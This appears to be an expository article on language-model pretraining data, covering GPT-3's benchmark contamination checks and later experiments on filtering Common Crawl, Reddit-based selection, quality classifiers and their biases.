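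The two counts are only loosely comparable. Brown and colleagues searched all of their filtered Common Crawl text, but GPT-3 was trained on less than half of it, so it may never have been trained on some of the matches. The switch from eight-word runs to nine-word runs cannot explain the increase, because longer runs are less likely to match by chance.

OpenAI had also tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's text before training. A program looked for 13-word runs that also occurred in a test and cut out each run, along with 200 characters on either side. A bug made it miss some overlaps, particularly in long documents such as books, and by the time OpenAI found out, retraining the model would have cost too much. Even without the bug, the program might have missed short questions, such as the 12-word sentence about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase.

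The matches seem to have made little difference to GPT-3's Winograd score. The model answered 90.2% of the matched questions correctly and 86.2% of the 109 others. Four more correct answers among the 109 would have closed the gap, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-3's best score was much lower, at 77.7%, on Winogrande, a newer test of the same kind for which the search found no matches. Winogrande's designers chose questions that language models tend to get wrong, so the lower score is not evidence that GPT-3 had memorized the older test.

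A match does not always mean that the training text contained the answer to a test question. More than 90% of the questions in three reading tests had matches, but in every match that Brown and colleagues checked, the training text contained only the passage that the question was about, which GPT-3 is also given during the test.

Radford and colleagues had tested GPT-2 on eight language modelling datasets, but Brown and colleagues had to drop six of them because so much of the text was in GPT-3's training data. Four of the six came from Wikipedia, which OpenAI had excluded from WebText to avoid this overlap but included in GPT-3's training data. The remaining two were LAMBADA and Penn Treebank. In LAMBADA, 43% of the examples had matches in the training data, but removing them barely changed the score, and Penn Treebank is older than the modern web.

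## What later experiments say about the two judgements

OpenAI judged that raw Common Crawl is poor training text and that pages resembling WebText and a few similar collections are good training text, but it published no measurements for either judgement. Other researchers have since tested both, mostly by training models that differ only in their training text.

### Raw and cleaned Common Crawl

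In the paper that introduced the Pile, Gao and colleagues trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters each, slightly fewer than GPT-2. Each model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, the size of WebText. One used raw English text from Common Crawl, one used CC-100, a version of Common Crawl cleaned with the CCNet software, and one used the Pile. Lower is better in every column except the percentage.

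| Training text | WikiText (perplexity) | LAMBADA (perplexity) | LAMBADA (% correct) | The Pile (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl | 11.75 | 19.84 | 43.8 | 1.13 |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 11.78 | 49.7 | 1.33 |
| The Pile | 5.59 | 12.78 | 50.1 | 0.94 |

The model trained on raw Common Crawl did clearly worst on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of passages from novels. But it did better than the model trained on CC-100, which is filtered, on unseen text from the Pile and on 21 of the Pile's 22 sources individually. One of those was OpenWebText2, so the model trained on unfiltered text was better at predicting pages popular on Reddit.

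Gao and colleagues suspect that CC-100 had lost too much variety. Its filter uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia and discards pages that this model predicts either very badly or very well. Lost variety can't fully explain the result, because raw Common Crawl also beat CC-100 on the Pile's own Wikipedia articles, though it lost on WikiText. Formatting differences may explain part of the result.

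"Raw" here means the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies, which keep many menus and other leftovers. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text again from the original pages with better software and applied the same cleaning rules to both versions. The new extraction raised the score on their main measure, CORE, from 20.7 to 24.5. CORE averages 22 tests, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect score. Some of the apparent low quality of Common Crawl's pages was therefore due to poor extraction. WebText did not have this problem because OpenAI had extracted its text with Dragnet and Newspaper.

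### Reddit links against simple rules

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), published the same year as the GPT-2 paper, contains the nearest thing to the comparison that paper lacks. Raffel and colleagues made a collection called C4 from one month of Common Crawl, using crude rules such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark and dropping pages with words from a list of offensive terms. They then made a second collection with an added Reddit test, keeping only pages whose addresses were on the list compiled by the OpenWebText effort.

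Most pages never appear on Reddit, so one month of Common Crawl gave them only about 2 gigabytes of text, and they had to process twelve months to get 17. They trained a model of 220 million parameters on each collection, then trained it further on examples from each test before scoring it.

| Training text | Size | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Common Crawl without the rules | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 78.78 | 68.04 |
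| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| C4 rules and Reddit list | 17 GB | 84.03 | 81.42 | 71.40 |

On GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding, and SQuAD, which tests reading, the crude rules added 1.8 to 3.3 points and the Reddit list added at most another 0.8. On three translation tests, the Reddit version did very slightly worse than C4. Training repeated the Reddit version about eight times, but this probably did little harm, since 64 repeats of a small part of C4 lowered the GLUE score by only 0.4 points.

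This supports OpenAI's low opinion of raw Common Crawl, but it also suggests that a few rules could have fixed most of the problem. Raffel and colleagues did not try the Reddit list without the rules, so the list alone might have brought much of the same improvement. The further training on each test may also have narrowed the gaps, and GPT-2 had no such training.

The best training text also depended on the test. A model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and self-published books scored 73.24 on SuperGLUE, well above one trained on C4. Almost all of the gain came from one reading test that draws heavily on fiction.

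In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) took the rules much further, training more than 70 models to decide how to clean 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The models had 1.71 billion parameters and differed only in their data. For each version of the data, they trained two models on different random samples to reduce the effect of chance on the result.

Removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once unexpectedly did little to help. It removed 90% of the text in the oldest snapshot, and a model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on the removed text. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages tend to appear in many snapshots. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better.

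The finished collection, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens, and models trained on it outscored models trained on other open collections. Its makers used no list of Reddit links and no classifier trained on WebText.

Li and colleagues found something similar with models of 6.9 billion parameters. RefinedWeb, which consists only of filtered Common Crawl, scored 36.9 on CORE. RedPajama and Dolma, which add sources such as Wikipedia, scored 35.3 and 35.0. In a smaller experiment, adding books, Wikipedia and other selected sources to C4 raised its score by 2.2 points, but adding them to the best filtered version of Common Crawl lowered its score by 1.2. Li and colleagues did not thoroughly measure how much scores vary between identical runs, so differences this small are uncertain. Still, the large share of WebText2 in GPT-3's training text may have helped mainly because the Common Crawl text was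 not very well filtered.

### GPT-2 rebuilt on filtered Common Crawl

Cheap hardware has made it possible to train GPT-2 itself on other text. Willison (2024) reported that in May 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy's software llm.c could train the smallest GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb in 90 minutes for $20. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports that the resulting model scored about 29.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) trained a model of the same size on OpenWebText and matched the HellaSwag scores of both OpenAI's original and Karpathy's version. But guessing scores 25%, so HellaSwag can hardly distinguish between models this small.

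On LAMBADA, however, a small GPT-2 trained on FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, scored nine points below the original, according to a hobbyist's model card on Hugging Face. The hobbyist attributes the gap to a lack of fiction in the training data. The model trained on OpenWebText also scored below the original, so there may be another cause, such as too little training.

*YuriiFormer* (2026) kept OpenWebText as the training text but changed the training method. Its small model reached a loss of 2.92 on OpenWebText (lower is better), compared with 3.12 for OpenAI's small GPT-2, but its HellaSwag score was about the same. The losses are not strictly comparable, because the text was prepared differently and OpenAI had trained its model on WebText rather than OpenWebText.

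Karpathy's nanochat project measures how long it takes to train a model that beats the full-sized GPT-2's CORE score of 25.65. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that this training cost about 43,000 dollars in 2019 and 73 dollars in January 2026. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, on GitHub, Karpathy attributes the drop to better chips, software and algorithms, as well as better data from FineWeb-Edu.

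The project's leaderboard, copied on GitLink, partly separates these causes. Changes of method in February 2026 cut the time by 9%, from 3.04 hours to 2.76. In March, switching to another dataset, NVIDIA's ClimbMix, cut it by a further 27%, to 2.02 hours. Part of that saving may not be real, because the March model beat GPT-2 by a smaller margin. Still, the choice of text matters a good deal even with the latest methods. The leaderboard has no entry for OpenWebText, so it can't show how much of the progress since 2019 came from no longer using Reddit links to choose text.

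### What the GPT-3 filter prefers

The second claim concerns the classifier. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better educated or more urban areas. The individual effects were modest. Doubling local home values was associated with a 1 percentage point increase in a school's average score, as was quadrupling the number of students. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

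An article's subject affected its score far more than its use of "I", "we" or "you". Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than those about food. Using any of those pronouns lowered an article's score by 5 points.

The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Across 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners, the filter's scores were only weakly correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12). The scores depended much more on the essay question, and essays about misleading advertisements scored highest by a wide margin. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

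These results don't settle whether the filter picks good training text, since a model could learn as much grammar from a false news report as from a true one.

### Stricter filters and other reference corpora

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao used GPT-3's random rule, with OpenWebText2 as the reference corpus, to make six 40-gigabyte collections from Common Crawl. The loosest filter discarded 41% of the text and the strictest 93%. He trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each collection. Average accuracy on 13 tests rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell. On almost every test, a looser filter did better than the strictest one, which was less strict than OpenAI's.

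Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people select hard for it. A loose filter removes mostly junk, but a very strict one has little junk left to remove and starts to discard good text that is unlike pages popular on Reddit. To check this, he counted the pages in each collection that resembled novels or medical abstracts. The share of novel-like pages stayed steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier.

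Li and colleagues varied only the reference corpus. For each corpus, they trained a simple word-based classifier, kept the 10% of pages it scored highest, and trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on those pages.

| Reference corpus | CORE |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (similar to GPT-3's) | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

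OpenWebText2, the collection most like WebText, came last. It scored below RefinedWeb's 36.9, although RefinedWeb had been through no such classifier. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues started from their own imitation of RefinedWeb. They tried looser filters only with the winning reference corpus, where keeping 10% of the documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. Gao's results suggest that OpenWebText2 might have done better with a looser filter.

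The winner combines OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, where Reddit users explain things in simple language. Reddit votes were therefore still used to choose training text in 2024, though the votes were now on explanations rather than links.

### Why a classifier helps at all

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) work out what the classifier's score means. They use this to explain why these filters raise models' scores even if resemblance to the reference corpus does not make a page good.

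Let $p_{HQ}(x)$ be the probability of drawing page *x* from the reference corpus ("high quality") and $p_{LQ}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the crawl ("low quality"). The classifier trains on equal numbers of pages from each, so the odds are even before it has any information about the page. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives the page the score

$$s(x)=\frac{\tfrac12\,p_{HQ}(x)}{\tfrac12\,p_{HQ}(x)+\tfrac12\,p_{LQ}(x)}=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)}$$

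Dividing top and bottom by $p_{LQ}(x)$ gives $s=r/(1+r)$, where $r=p_{HQ}(x)/p_{LQ}(x)$. The score therefore depends only on how much more common a page is in the reference corpus than in the crawl, not on how common it is in the reference corpus. Suppose three kinds of page had these shares (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of page | Share of reference corpus | Share of crawl | Ratio | Score |
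|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 10% | 5% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Science explainers | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Spam | 0.01% | 20% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Explainers score higher than news, although news is ten times as common in the reference corpus. A cutoff at 0.5 removes the spam and keeps the rest. This is a great improvement, but news still outnumbers explainers 50 to 1, as it did in the crawl, rather than 10 to 1 as in the reference corpus. A cutoff at 0.8 removes the news as well. A model trained on what remains would be worse at predicting the reference corpus, because its training text would include no news, one of the main kinds of text in that corpus.

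Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring share of a large web collection, varying the size of that share. With most reference corpora, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose as they kept less. The models also got better at predicting the reference corpus at first, but then got worse, except when the reference corpus was ARC-Easy itself. With two of the other corpora, strict filtering left the models worse at predicting the reference corpus than a model trained on the unfiltered collection. If the filter worked by imitation, these predictions should have improved steadily as the filtering became stricter.

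Nait Saada and colleagues then sorted one reference corpus into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models kept improving on the top group and got much worse on the bottom one. In effect, the filter ignores the part of the reference corpus that looks like ordinary web text, which the researchers think is probably its worst part. They also tried a method that, unlike the filter, chooses pages whose overall mixture matches the reference corpus. With a general reference corpus, models trained on these pages predicted the corpus better than models trained on filtered pages, but scored lower on ARC-Easy.

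The classifier could select better training text than its own reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues made a very large reference corpus from the top 20% of the web collection, and a model trained directly on it scored 50.1% on their test. They then used that corpus as the reference for a second round of filtering and kept the top 1%, and a model trained on the result scored 53.8%. The reference corpus still contained plenty of bad text, so a carefully chosen one might be harder to beat.

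The researchers describe such filtering as "removing the 'bad', not only imitating the 'good'". The evidence against plain imitation is strong, but it is less clear that the discarded text is bad for every purpose. If the score measured quality in general, training on high-scoring pages should also help a model predict low-scoring ones. It did not, although training on cleaner text mostly did help a model predict bad text that the researchers had made by shuffling the words of some documents. The filter may mainly be moving the training text closer to the benchmarks, as Trinh and Le did openly in 2018.

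WebText was not among the reference corpora in these experiments. The experiments also kept a fixed share of documents, taken from the top scores, whereas GPT-3's filter used a random draw. In the invented example, OpenAI's rule would keep about 7.5% of the news and 46% of the explainers. News would outnumber explainers about 8 to 1, a ratio much closer to the reference corpus than either cutoff would give. But the crawl contains so much spam that nearly as much spam as explainers would get through. GPT-3's filter may therefore have matched its reference corpora more closely, and removed less bad text, than the filters in these experiments.

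### Rewriting a page to pass

Newer classifiers learn from a language model's ratings rather than from a reference corpus. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. A model trained on the kept pages scored 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, compared with 33% for a model trained on FineWeb. On ARC, the larger set that includes ARC-Easy, it scored 57%, compared with 46%. It was also better than the FineWeb model at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse on Reddit posts and the web at large.

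These classifiers still respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. Three classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, gave the new versions higher scores on average, and 5% to 7% of the pages passed a filter they had failed before. Some of these pages may deserve to pass, since rewriting can make a page clearer and remove clutter.

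The ratings that such classifiers learn from may also be too generous. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the same instructions, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. These pages were the ones whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.
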